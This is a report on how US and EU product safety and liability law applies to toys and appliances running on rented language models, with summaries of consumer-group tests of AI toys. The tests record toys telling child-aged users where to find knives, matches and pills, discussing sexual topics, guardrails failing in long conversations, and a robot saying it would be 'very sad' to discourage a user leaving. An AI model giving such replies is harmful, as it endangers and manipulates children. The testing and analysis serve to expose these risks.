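# Product safety and liability law for toys and appliances that run on another company's language model

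## How a language model gets into a toy or appliance, and which laws apply

Conversational toys and appliances are ordinary consumer goods with an added microphone, speaker and internet connection. Their replies come from remote computers running a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces replies by repeatedly sampling likely next words. Few toy or appliance companies build their own model. Most rent one from a model provider, such as OpenAI or Google, through an API, a paid connection that sends the user's words to the model and returns its reply. The device brand, the company whose name is on the box, therefore sells a product whose most important part another company owns and keeps changing.

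Such products are no longer rare. A search for "AI toys" on Amazon returned over 2,000 results, priced from under $10 to $999, according to a letter from two US senators that Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published in March.

Talking toys existed before toys that use language models. Mattel's Hello Barbie, released in 2015, also sent a child's voice to a server, but the server chose its answer from thousands of lines that writers had composed in advance. Mattel could therefore have read everything the doll would ever say before selling it. Current toys, as *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) points out, run on models similar to those behind chatbots for adults, and compose a new reply each time.

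Two hypothetical products illustrate the legal questions. One is a plush bear that only talks, made for children aged 3 to 8. The other is a voice-controlled electric oven whose language model can also turn on the heat.

### From the microphone to the reply

The device brand decides when a toy listens, for example by having a child squeeze a bear's paw to ask a question. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the US consumer group PIRG. Three of the toys worked, and each listened differently. One recorded only while the user held a button. Another waited for a wake word and kept recording for ten seconds after the speech ended. The third listened whenever it was on. The brand can change some of this after sale by updating the firmware, the software inside the toy.

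The bear sends the sound over the home wifi to a server that the brand runs or rents. *Using Your Own API*, a guide from FoloToy, the Singapore-based maker of the Kumma bear, describes how such a server works. The server sends the audio to a speech-to-text service, the resulting text to a language model, and the model's answer to a text-to-speech service, then returns sound files for the toy to play in order. The guide lists several possible suppliers for each of the three services. One exchange with a bear can therefore involve three companies besides the brand, and whoever runs the server can replace any of them by editing a settings file.

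Errors can occur before the language model is involved. The Miko 3 robot sometimes misheard its wake phrase as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for players 17 and over, and talked about the game to a user whose age the testers had set to five.

Once the brand's server has a transcript, it assembles a request that includes much more than the child's five words. Written instructions come first, and might tell the model to speak as a cheerful bear, keep to short sentences and never explain how to use fire. The server also has to resend the earlier conversation each time, because the model has no access to any message the request leaves out, as OpenAI's *Advanced usage* warns. ToyTalk, the research system in *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), sends the last 12 messages and a running summary of what came before. Miko 3 carried over almost nothing. When a researcher told it his favourite colour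 and immediately asked what it was, the robot could not answer.

All of this belongs to the brand, which can rewrite the instructions at any time without touching the toy or telling the buyer. Some brands also give customers some control. Curio, a Californian toy company, lets parents add their own prompts through an app, and Kumma's owners could choose a different model on a website. If a parent's addition helps to produce a bad reply, the brand wrote only part of the request that led to it.

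The request then goes through the API to the model provider, which controls the model, the machines it runs on and the terms of access. Those terms can conflict with the product's intended use. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that it permits no users under 13. All the children the bear is intended for are younger than that, yet OpenAI let toy companies build on its models provided that they "keep minors safe". It also said that it offers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors traffic for policy violations. The PIRG team could not establish whether toy companies have to use the tools.

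When PIRG signed up as a developer in 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. Only Anthropic asked what applicants planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each.

Filters and the written instructions together make up the guardrails, the measures meant to keep replies within limits. It is harder to say where a filter sits, because it can check the child's words before they reach the model or the model's reply before the child hears it, and either the brand or the provider can run it. FoloToy's server accepts only replies that are streamed a few words at a time, so that the toy can start speaking early. A filter that has to read the whole reply first makes the child wait, while one that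 reads fragments may catch a problem only after the toy has said half of it.

Several companies may hold a record of the conversation by the time the bear speaks. Curio says it deletes audio after turning it into text and deletes transcripts after 90 days, or sooner if a parent chooses. Murray and colleagues found that Curio's privacy policy listed four other companies that might collect or keep a child's information, including OpenAI and Perplexity AI. Miko's policy allowed it to keep biometric data for up to three years and named no recipients, and the team found no policy for Kumma. These records matter for more than privacy, because the transcript is usually the best evidence of what a toy said. If a family takes four months to find a lawyer, the brand's copy could be gone, and any other copy could be held by a company the family has never dealt with.

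### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model generates a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time instead of looking it up. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one before drawing.

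In a simplified case, the bear's reply has reached "First we need to" and the next word can only be "ask", with a probability of 90%, or "find", with 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged. At 0.7, the default in FoloToy's guide, the probability of "find" drops to about 4%, or one reply in 24. The chosen word affects the rest of the reply, because "ask" leads naturally to a grown-up and "find" leads to the matches. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the worse reply rarer, but still possible.

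Identical requests can produce different replies even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the likeliest word. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to how busy the servers are. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. A computer that adds 0.1 to a one followed by twenty zeros, then subtracts the large number, gets 0 instead of 0.1. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the sums. Occasionally the tiny difference changes which of two nearly equal words is chosen, and the reply continues differently from there. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different texts in one test by Thinking Machines. The company describes a fix, but whoever operates the servers has to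 apply it, and a toy brand renting access by API does not operate them. OpenAI describes its outputs as "non-deterministic by default" and offers a setting that makes them mostly repeatable.

Perfect repeatability would be of limited help. A toy bear that always answered a question the same way could repeat a bad answer, and children seldom phrase a question the same way twice.

Lawyers will call this probabilistic behaviour, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. A claim about safety therefore has to be about how often unsafe outputs occur. For this reason, Murray and colleagues presented the replies they recorded as a sample. Companies can expect individual replies to be unpredictable, and the US law firm FKKS advises them that "we didn't expect it to say that" is unlikely to work as a defence.

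### Why the model can change or vanish while the bear stays the same

A toy bear may run on a different language model two years after it is sold, even though it looks the same. Sometimes the change is small and nobody tells the family. OpenAI, for example, changes the configuration of its models from time to time and warns that outputs may differ as a result. It attaches a code to each reply, which developers can monitor to detect these changes.

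Retiring a model is more drastic, because a toy that still calls it after its shutdown date will get an error instead of an answer, unless the brand has switched the toy to another model or arranged special access. OpenAI lists 14 January 2027 as the last day for GPT-4o, which Kumma used by default in 2025, and recommends the newer gpt-6-luna as a replacement. It also plans to shut down three text-to-speech models on 6 January and whisper-1, the speech recogniser in FoloToy's own example, on 26 February.

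OpenAI announced the shutdown of GPT-4o on 14 October, three months ahead. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. It can retire preview models with about two weeks' notice. One developer on OpenAI's community forum objected that the GPT-4o shutdown came "without required notice". Another asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until a replacement existed that behaved the same way. The second complaint is more relevant to product safety because a new model can change how a toy behaves. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through the old and new models and compare the results before switching. If a toy brand skips this step, its safety tests cover only the toy running the old model.

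A provider can also cut off a brand's access to its model. OpenAI did this to FoloToy in November 2025, after PIRG's findings on FoloToy's bear, Kumma, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). A toy also loses access to the model if the brand goes out of business and its server closes. Curio describes its toys without wifi as "just a regular plush".

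All of this is technically avoidable. *The Easy Way to Build Interactive AI Toys for Your Kids* describes Open Toys, a do-it-yourself system that runs the model on a computer in the owner's home. The model stays the same until the owner replaces it, but nobody can repair it remotely. A brand with remote control can, in an afternoon, correct every bear it has sold, which is not possible for a physical defect such as a loose eye.

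### Speaking and acting

The oven uses the same chain with one addition. Along with the instructions, its brand sends the model a list of commands, such as one that sets the temperature and another that starts a timer. If the user says "get it hot for pizza", the model, which produces only text, can reply with a line naming a command and a figure. The brand has set up the oven's software to carry out such commands, so the model's text can control the heating element.

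Whether the model can operate the hardware or only talk makes a great difference legally. If the model in an oven misreads a remark and turns on the heat in an empty kitchen, with a plastic tray inside the oven, the result is a fire, and product law has long dealt with appliance fires. Engineers also have familiar safeguards, such as a thermostat that no command can override or a button that someone must press at the oven. If a toy bear explains where people keep matches, a child must hear, understand and act on the explanation before anyone gets burned. Lawyers can then dispute whether words are a safety hazard at all, and whether the bear, the child or the parent who left the matches out caused the burn.

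The distinction between speech and physical action also applies to what a single oven does. If an oven's voice assistant tells the owner that pink chicken is safe to eat, the oven has only produced speech, and the company whose brand is on it can raise the same arguments as the bear's maker.

### Safety regulation and liability

Safety regulation and liability law both govern these products, but they apply at different times and serve different people. Safety regulation places duties on companies whether or not anyone has been harmed. Before sale, a company may have to assess risks, test the product, keep technical files and attach labels. After sale, it must watch for problems, report them and sometimes recall the product. The main enforcer in the United States is the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), while in the EU each member state's market surveillance authorities enforce the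 rules. These authorities can seek penalties or take goods off the market, but they do not compensate injured people.

A liability case starts when a person who has suffered harm wants a company to pay for it. A court decides whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the injury. If a child burns a hand after talking to a toy bear, a regulator considers every such bear on the market, while the court considers that child's injury. The regulator and the court can reach different conclusions. Under the US Consumer Product Safety Act (CPSA), a company that meets the federal safety rules can still be liable to an injured person. Under the new EU Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, though the company may try to disprove the defect.

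A company could comply with privacy and advertising law and still sell a dangerous toy, because those laws are separate from product safety and liability law. In their March 2026 letter, the senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to act against AI toy sellers over children's data and unproven educational claims.

| Branch | Law | What it covers here | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, US | Federal Hazardous Substances Act | Bear | 1960, amended since |
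| Safety, US | Consumer Product Safety Act | Bear and oven | 1972 |
| Safety, US | Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act | Bear: outside testing of children's products | 2008, in stages |
| Safety, US | Federal toy standard, ASTM F963 | Bear | 2009; current edition 20 April 2024 |
| Safety, EU | Toy Safety Directive, 2009/48/EC | Bear, until the new regulation takes over | 20 July 2011 |
| Safety, EU | Toy Safety Regulation, 2025/2509 | Bear | 1 August 2030 |
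| Safety, EU | Radio Equipment Directive, 2014/53/EU | Bear and oven, because both use wifi; includes electrical safety | 13 June 2016; cybersecurity rules 1 August 2025 |
| Safety, EU | General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), 2023/988 | Risks that the more specific laws leave out | 13 December 2024 |
| Safety, EU | AI Act, 2024/1689 | Some AI in consumer products | In stages from 2 February 2025; high-risk duties for AI in regulated products still to come |
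| Safety, EU | Cyber Resilience Act, 2024/2847 | Security of connected products | 11 December 2027; some reporting duties 11 September 2026 |
| Liability, US | State law on defective products, negligence and warranty | Bear and oven | No single date; differs by state |
| Liability, EU | Old Product Liability Directive, 85/374/EEC | Products already on the market when the new directive takes over | 30 July 1988 |
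| Liability, EU | New Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853 | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | 9 December 2026 |

Which of the last two rows applies depends on when the individual bear reached the market, not on when the brand designed it or when the child was hurt. Two bears from one production run fall under different liability laws if one was supplied to a shop in the first week of December 2026 and the other at Christmas, even though the same server generates replies for both and the brand may switch both to a new language model in January.

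## What tests of AI toys have found

Much of the public evidence about AI toys comes from consumer groups, a children's media nonprofit and news organisations. Their testers buy the toys, ask them questions such as where to find knives, and record the answers. These tests can prove that a toy is capable of giving a dangerous answer, but they don't show how often a child would hear one, which a court or regulator needs to know.

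### The first four toys

PIRG has published an annual report on dangerous toys for four decades, and the November 2025 report was the first to include toys with chatbots. Murray and colleagues picked four that cost less than $200. Curio's Grok is a $99 stuffed rocket for ages 3 to 12, and Miko 3 is a $199 robot on wheels for ages 5 to 10. FoloToy sold its teddy bear, Kumma, for $99 without giving an age range. The fourth toy, the $97 Robot MINI, could not hold an internet connection long enough for testing.

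The researchers asked the toys some questions from a list at the very start of a conversation. They also raised the same subjects during conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, because guardrails often fail when a user approaches a topic gradually. They set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no such setting. Adults did all the testing, though the team consulted developmental psychologists about the method.

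Early in a conversation, all three working toys tended to avoid questions about sex, drugs and violence. They did less well when the team asked about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. Grok refused most of these questions but suggested looking in a kitchen drawer for plastic bags. Miko 3 gave likely places to find plastic bags and matches. Kumma did the same for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. It sometimes also recommended an adult's help, which FoloToy could call a warning, but the answer would still tell a five-year-old where to look.

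The toys differed more in longer conversations. Grok readily discussed the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology but refused to give the user an imaginary weapon. Miko 3 forgot nearly everything between one question and the next, which made it a dull companion but also gave conversations little chance to drift. Kumma could stay on a subject for an hour, and its guardrails failed. OpenAI had acknowledged the general problem that August, writing that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Toy brands therefore face a trade-off, because the memory that makes a toy a better companion also gives a bad conversation more time to develop.

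Murray and colleagues also told the toys they wanted to leave. Miko 3 once replied that it would feel "very sad", and when a researcher wanted to play with friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. Grok sometimes accepted a goodbye and sometimes proposed another game. None of the toys could alert a parent when a worrying subject came up. Miko's app reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the team had used the robot for over an hour, and the time limits Miko sold with its subscription did not affect the robot itself. These details will matter if a brand argues that parents should have supervised the toy, because the parents were relying on the brand's own tools.

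The team did not calculate failure rates. A toy that gives a bad answer one time in 24 will pass a single-question test 96% of the time, so some of Grok's refusals may have been due to chance, and a second tester might have gotten better answers from Kumma. The tests also did not identify any child who had been hurt after following a toy's advice. Murray and colleagues cite at least 150,000 toy-related deaths and emergency-room injuries a year among US children aged 14 and under, but that figure covers all kinds of toys.

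### The Kumma case

Kumma came with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its default model. In one conversation using that model, a researcher talked to the bear about the cartoon Peppa Pig and innocent things to do on a date, then introduced the word "kink". Kumma explained the term, listed several varieties and asked which would be most fun to explore. In other conversations, some lasting up to an hour, it described sexual role play in detail, including teacher-student and parent-child scenarios that it had brought up itself.

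Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to use the word "kink", and a brand could argue that only an adult tester would start such a conversation. That argument is reasonable for the opening question but weaker for what followed, because the bear, Kumma, kept adding ideas unprompted. It is very weak for the questions about matches and knives, which a small child might ask and which Kumma answered without an hour of preparation.

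Kumma gave its most detailed answer about matches after the researchers switched the bear to Mistral Large, made by the French company Mistral. It explained in four numbered steps how to light a match, addressed the user as "little buddy" and ended with a warning never to play with matches alone. Later accounts tend to combine this finding with the bear's sexual conversations, which involved a different provider's model. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* lists the two together and names OpenAI as the company whose model powered the bear. The difference matters when deciding which company should answer for which reply, because the $99 bear's two best-known failures involved models from two providers, and nothing on its exterior showed which one was running.

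PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025, and within a week OpenAI had suspended FoloToy's access to its models. FoloToy stopped selling all its AI toys, which the Office of Senator Gillibrand later acknowledged in the senators' letter. The company made changes after a safety audit, as The National (2025) reported. Kumma was back on sale by 12 December, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

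Accounts still conflict on which model the toy used when it came back. FoloToy advertised GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, and was still doing so in March 2026, when OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked. Other accounts name Coze, a chatbot-building platform owned by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Both could be partly right, since FoloToy's system lets owners change models, and one supplier may have provided the default and the other an option. FoloToy's claim is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have opened a new account under another name, or may be running one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download, though GPT-5.1 is not among those. PIRG also raised the possibility that FoloToy's claim was false.

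The Kumma bear had improved when PIRG tested it again for its November 2026 report, cutting off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). A brand can evidently correct this kind of failure within a year. The cause of the improvement is less clear, because the model, the written instructions and the filters may all have changed since the first test, and an outside tester hears only the final reply.

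### The bunny that failed twice

On 11 December 2025, PIRG researchers R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich published *The risks of AI toys for kids*, a follow-up that included the Alilo Smart AI Bunny. Alilo intends the bunny for children aged three and up, and Amazon sold it for $84.99. It supposedly ran on GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of Kumma's default model. Futurism's *Toys With Emotions* reports that the bunny defined "kink" when a researcher asked, then introduced further sexual ideas without being asked. Two unrelated brands had now put OpenAI models into soft toys with much the same result, which makes it harder to blame the problem on carelessness by Kumma's maker in Singapore alone.

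Alilo told NBC News that month that it was "conducting a rigorous and detailed review and verification process". In November 2026 PIRG tested seven toys, including the bunny, which again gave sexually explicit answers. It also told researchers where to look for batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags. Daily Voice quotes PIRG as saying that "whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient". The second failure is worse for Alilo than the first, because after PIRG's warning the company could no longer say that it had not known about the problem.

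The other toy that gave explicit answers, the GoLabs AI Panda, was new to the tests. The $120 stuffed animal gave researchers a ten-point list of places to find knives and step-by-step directions for lighting a match. Guardrails on both the panda and the bunny became less reliable as the conversation went on, as Kumma's had in 2025.

PIRG's researchers found that Curio's Grok still listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on, as did the Kamomo, a robotic pet made by Ropet. The Kamomo also unexpectedly took photographs of a researcher, including in a "Minor Mode" that Ropet says stops it from taking new ones. Carley (2026) reports in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* that a toy yeti, the Ebloma ILY, gave directions for finding batteries and plastic bags.

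PIRG's results are better evidence about individual toys than about the market. Two of the seven toys were explicit, but PIRG chooses which toys to buy, and seven would be too few to estimate how common such toys are even if it had picked them at random. The evidence is strongest for the bunny, which failed in two rounds of testing eleven months apart.

### A percentage and a plush cat

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that studies children and technology, came closer to measuring how often AI toys give unsuitable replies. In January 2026 it assessed Miko 3, Curio's Grem and a toy dinosaur called Bondu. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) classed 27% of the toys' outputs as inappropriate for children and rated AI toys "Unacceptable". The inappropriate outputs covered drugs, sex and risky activities. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports one example, in which Miko 3 gave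 advice on where to jump from.

The percentage of replies rated inappropriate depends on what the testers asked and on who decides what counts as inappropriate. Questions about drugs and rooftops will produce a much higher number than questions about dinosaurs, and a parent who would be horrified by advice on jumping might not mind a vague answer about religion. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a child hears something unsuitable in every fourth reply, but it does show that the failures were not confined to one or two isolated replies.

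Common Sense Media advised parents to keep the toys away from children under 5 and to use "extreme caution" between the ages of 6 and 13. Both pieces of advice would apply to the talking bear in this report, which is for ages 3 to 8. Curio responded when Klein asked about the findings, but the makers of Bondu and Miko did not. In a poll that Common Sense Media published with the assessment, 83% of parents were already at least moderately concerned about the collection of personal information, though their concern doesn't show that the toys are dangerous.

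NBC News ran its own tests in 2025 and again in November 2026. The second round included the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat that its maker advertised for children as young as three, promising "storytelling, learning & safe roleplay". *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the cat told testers about mass killings and rape in Myanmar, described the Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners in graphic detail and defined gang rape. Other toys switched from English to Mandarin without warning or had trouble spelling "apple".

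Unlike most of the others, the cat's answers were largely accurate. An adult who put the same questions to a chatbot would want roughly those answers. The problem was that the toy gave them to a user who might be three, and a filter that checks only whether statements are true would not have caught the problem. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that several large retailers, including Amazon, have since removed the cat or other AI toys from sale.

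### Children and ovens

Adults who pose as children to test what a toy will say cannot find out what a child would do after hearing it. Some children would ignore a list of places to find knives and others would go and look. In 2025 Murray and colleagues thought it too early for long-term studies or solid data on how chatbots affect children. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, said in NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* that companies had released everything "with no regulation and no research".

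No one has yet followed a generation of children who grew up with AI toys, so developmental psychologists have offered predictions. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told a US Senate committee that bots which interfere with the bond between young children and their caregivers have "unknown, but likely damaging consequences". He was reasoning from theories about attachment to parents, which is a sensible place to start without long-term studies. His prediction would be weak evidence in a lawsuit over one child, because the family has to connect a particular toy to a particular harm.

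None of the tests described here involved an appliance, so they don't show how often a language model would misread an instruction to an oven. The nearest result is that the Miko 3 robot repeatedly misheard its own name, which led it to make a remark about a video game. A similar mistake in an oven could produce the wrong command. An oven would be easier to test than a toy, because an engineer can compare the temperature the user asked for with the one the model set, while whether a toy bear's reply is suitable for a five-year-old is a matter of opinion.

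### Who may build a toy on whose model

After two rounds of toy tests, PIRG turned to the companies that supply the models. Cross and Erlich's *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*, published on 2 March 2026, examined how five providers vet the developers who pay for access. PIRG signed up as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*.

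Anthropic was the only provider to ask about minors, but the question made little difference. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG built a simulated teddy bear within minutes on each of three platforms, run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Asking whether a product is for children protects them only if the provider acts on the answer.

The providers' age rules are stricter than their sign-up pages, as this comparison drawn from Landymore, NBC News and Gadget Review shows.

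| Provider | Age rule | Asked about purpose and minors? | Did PIRG build a test bear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No users under 13; developers may make children's products if they "keep minors safe" | No | Yes |
| Google | Developers may not use the Gemini API in products for under-18s | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Users of its chatbot must be at least 18 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No chatbot users under 13 | No | No |
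| xAI | No chatbot users under 13 | No | No |

Google's written policy forbids the use of its models in children's toys, yet PIRG found at least five AI toys online that were advertised as using Gemini. Some of those claims may be false, since a famous model's name helps to sell a toy. If they are true, the ban has done little except give Google a policy to cite after something goes wrong. OpenAI permits children's products and leaves each developer to make them suitable. In a letter from Senator Gillibrand's office, senators asked why OpenAI would agree to a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, when it tells users that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13.

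OpenAI told PIRG that its rules apply to every developer using its API, that it acts against those who break them, and that it runs classifiers, programs that scan text for prohibited content, to help prevent harm to minors. It suspended FoloToy, for example, though it did so after a consumer group had published the transcripts. In *AI chatbots aren't for kids*, PIRG's president, Park (2026), objects that AI companies are handing child safety to "third-party companies we know nothing about".

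The age rules also cause problems in retail listings. In November 2026, a coalition of more than 155 child safety groups and experts counted over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Many of the listings promoted a toy for children as young as 3 while giving its age setting as 16 to 18, Daily Voice reports. One plush bunny advertised for children as young as 3 could use ChatGPT, although the chatbot's terms set a minimum age of 13. A seller who follows both the model provider's age rule and the toy trade's usual practices ends up marketing a toy for toddlers that its own listing says is unsuitable for them.

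## Who is the manufacturer under safety regulation

Safety law places most duties on the manufacturer, so a regulator that reads PIRG's transcripts must first decide which company that is. The talking bear has at least four candidates: the factory that sews it, the company that imports it, the brand on its label and the provider of the model that generates its replies. US law can count several of them as manufacturers. Under EU law, the manufacturer is normally the company that sells the bear under its own name.

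### Making, importing and labelling in the United States

The CPSA defines a manufacturer as any person who "manufactures or imports a consumer product", and manufacturing includes producing and assembling, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade*, an online copy of the statute. If a factory in Shenzhen makes a talking bear for a brand in Ohio and a trading company in California imports it, the factory is a manufacturer because it made the bear. The trading company is also a manufacturer because it imported the bear, even if it knows nothing about how the bear works. Counting importers as manufacturers gives the CPSC a company in the US to pursue when the factory is overseas.

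The Ohio company, which neither made nor imported the bear, is a private labeler under the CPSA, meaning that it owns the brand on a product that "bears a private label". A product bears a private label when the brand on it belongs to someone other than a manufacturer, the brand's owner agreed to its use, and no manufacturer's brand appears on the label. If the Ohio company had imported the bear, it would be a manufacturer instead. A wholesaler that buys bears from the trading company and sells them to toy shops is a distributor, a category that excludes manufacturers and retailers.

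Congress expected some products to have several responsible companies. The CPSA's section on safety certificates has a heading for "products with more than one manufacturer" and requires every manufacturer and the private labeler to certify the product (text on GovInfo, the US government's online archive of its laws). The CPSC can choose one company to certify for the others.

The oven is a simpler case. Assembling it in Tennessee from a bought-in heating element, circuit board and microphone would make its brand a manufacturer. The suppliers of those parts may be manufacturers too, since the CPSA's definition of a consumer product includes component parts. That raises the question of whether the language model is also a component part.

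### Whether a hosted model is part of the bear

The Consumer Product Safety Act, in the version published by the US Government Publishing Office, defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof, produced or distributed" for sale to consumers or for their personal use or enjoyment. If the model on the provider's servers is a component part of the bear, the provider manufactures a consumer product and would share the duties of the factory and the importer, including the duty to report hazards. If the model is not a component, the CPSC has to deal with the companies that make, import or sell the bear.

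The model is arguably covered because the brand is selling a talking bear, and the model contributes more to that product than a part such as the eyes. The definition doesn't require a component to be inside the product or the consumer to buy it separately. It is enough that the component is produced for consumers to use or enjoy. The provider might rely on an exclusion, reproduced in APECCP's *§ 2052. Definitions*, for articles "not customarily produced or distributed" for consumers, but huge numbers of consumers use the same models through chatbots. Google's ban on children's products would not help it much either, because the definition covers consumers of any age.

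The case against treating a hosted model as a component starts with the word "article", which in ordinary English means a thing someone can pick up. Congress wrote the definition in 1972, and the CPSA's other terms describe what companies do with goods, such as importing them, delivering them and holding them for sale. A hosted model stays in the data centre, and the brand never receives a copy. It buys replies one request at a time, much as it might pay an actor to voice the toy by telephone. If every service that a connected toy depends on were a component, the family's internet provider would also be a manufacturer of toy components.

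If the brand rents the model through an API, the case against treating the model's developer as a manufacturer looks stronger than the case for it. Comparing the developer to an internet company goes too far, though, because an internet company only carries the bear's words, while the model generates them. The answer probably changes if the brand stores the model on a chip inside the bear, because the chip is plainly a component and the software comes with it. The developer might then be a manufacturer of the bear with the chip but not of one that gives the same replies by using the same model through an API.

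The CPSC may never need to decide whether the model provider is a manufacturer. If words can be a safety hazard at all, the agency can treat what the toy bear says as a feature of the bear and pursue the importer and the brand. Those companies would then have to take the matter up with the model provider. Courts apply separate rules to component makers when an injured person sues.

### The name on the box in the EU

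The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), defines a manufacturer as anyone who makes a product, or has it designed or made, and markets it under their own name or trademark. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), the new Toy Safety Regulation, repeats the definition for toys. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) give the example of a company that becomes the manufacturer of mugs by buying them from another company, adding its own logo and selling them.

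If the Ohio brand sells its bear in Germany, the brand is the manufacturer, and the Shenzhen factory is not, because it does not market the bear under its own name. A German company that brings the bear into the EU is the importer, a separate role in EU law with its own duties. Under the new toy rules, the importer must check that the brand has carried out the conformity assessment, the procedure by which a maker shows that a product meets EU safety requirements. It must also check the warnings, the CE mark and the digital product passport, an online record of the toy's compliance. It must add its own name and address, and for ten years it must be able to produce the brand's technical file if an authority asks for it.

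These checks suit a product that does not change after it is packed. An importer can compare a toy bear with the description in its file, but the file may describe a language model that the brand replaced during shipping. The importer must make sure that storage and transport do not compromise the toy's compliance, but the list of importers' duties includes no similar duty for the server that runs the model.

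A brand can also appoint an authorised representative, an EU company that acts for it under a written mandate. The representative keeps the documents and answers the authorities' questions, but it cannot take over the brand's duty to design a safe toy or write the technical file. The Toy Safety Regulation requires the representative to tell the authorities immediately if it has reason to believe that a toy presents a risk. The GPSR requires it at least to tell the manufacturer. Distributors, such as toy shops, mainly check that the markings, warnings and instructions are there, and must not sell a toy that they have reason to believe breaks the rules.

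The GPSR's detailed duties for manufacturers and importers do not apply to the bear or the oven, because more specific EU laws cover toys and wifi devices. The one GPSR rule that still applies is that companies may sell only safe products, and it fills gaps in those laws. Taylor Wessing (2026), an international law firm, describes the same division for toys. Eduverse's *Toy Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2025/2509)* explains that the 2009 Toy Safety Directive applies to the bear until the new toy rules take over in 2030. That directive, too, defines the manufacturer by the name on the toy.

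The model provider fits none of these roles well, because it does not market the bear, import it or supply it to a shop. It might still be the manufacturer of a different product. The GPSR defines a product as "any item", and the European Commission interprets this to include software, even chatbots, which would make OpenAI the manufacturer of ChatGPT. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, though. They also exclude services, and access to a model through an API looks much more like a service than a chatbot app does.

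The GPSR also requires anyone assessing a product's safety to consider "non-embedded items that are meant to determine, change or complete" the way it works. The hosted model behind a talking bear fits this description well. The brand must therefore include the model's behaviour in its safety assessment, but this rule does not make the model's provider a manufacturer.

### Whether changing the model creates a new manufacturer

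In the EU, a company that substantially modifies someone else's product, physically or digitally, can take on the manufacturer's duties. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, a change is substantial if it affects safety, was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and either creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Changes that consumers make for their own use do not count. The Toy Safety Regulation has a similar test, based on whether the manufacturer foresaw or planned the change.

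Suppose the provider retires the bear's language model and the brand switches to one that is more likely to discuss matches. The brand was already the manufacturer, so the modification rule doesn't change who is responsible. The brand must update its technical file, and the new regulation requires the toy to stay safe for as long as a child can be expected to use it.

The case is harder when the provider changes a model that the bear already uses. If the replies get worse, the brand might argue that the provider has modified the bear. But providers publish retirement dates and warn that outputs may change, so a competent risk assessment would have covered such changes. An authority could therefore reply that the brand's assessment was inadequate from the start.

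The wording of each law also makes it very unlikely that a model provider would become the manufacturer of the bear or the oven by updating its model, either now or after August 2030. The GPSR's modification rule does not apply to toys or wifi devices. The Toy Safety Regulation applies its rule to a company that modifies a toy "and makes it available on the market", and a model provider supplies no toys. The brand could rely on an introductory recital that leaves out that condition, but a recital cannot override an article. The 2009 directive is narrower still, since only an importer or distributor can become the manufacturer by modifying a toy. The Radio Equipment Directive, which covers the oven, has the same limit.

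If a distributor, such as a German wholesaler, runs its own server for the toy bears it sells and switches them to a cheaper model before delivering them to shops, it modifies the bears and then supplies them. It would probably be the manufacturer if the cheaper model made the bears less safe. The result is less satisfactory if a company buys a bankrupt brand's server and changes the model for bears that children already own. That company has modified the bears without supplying any, so it may not be a manufacturer, and the original manufacturer no longer exists.

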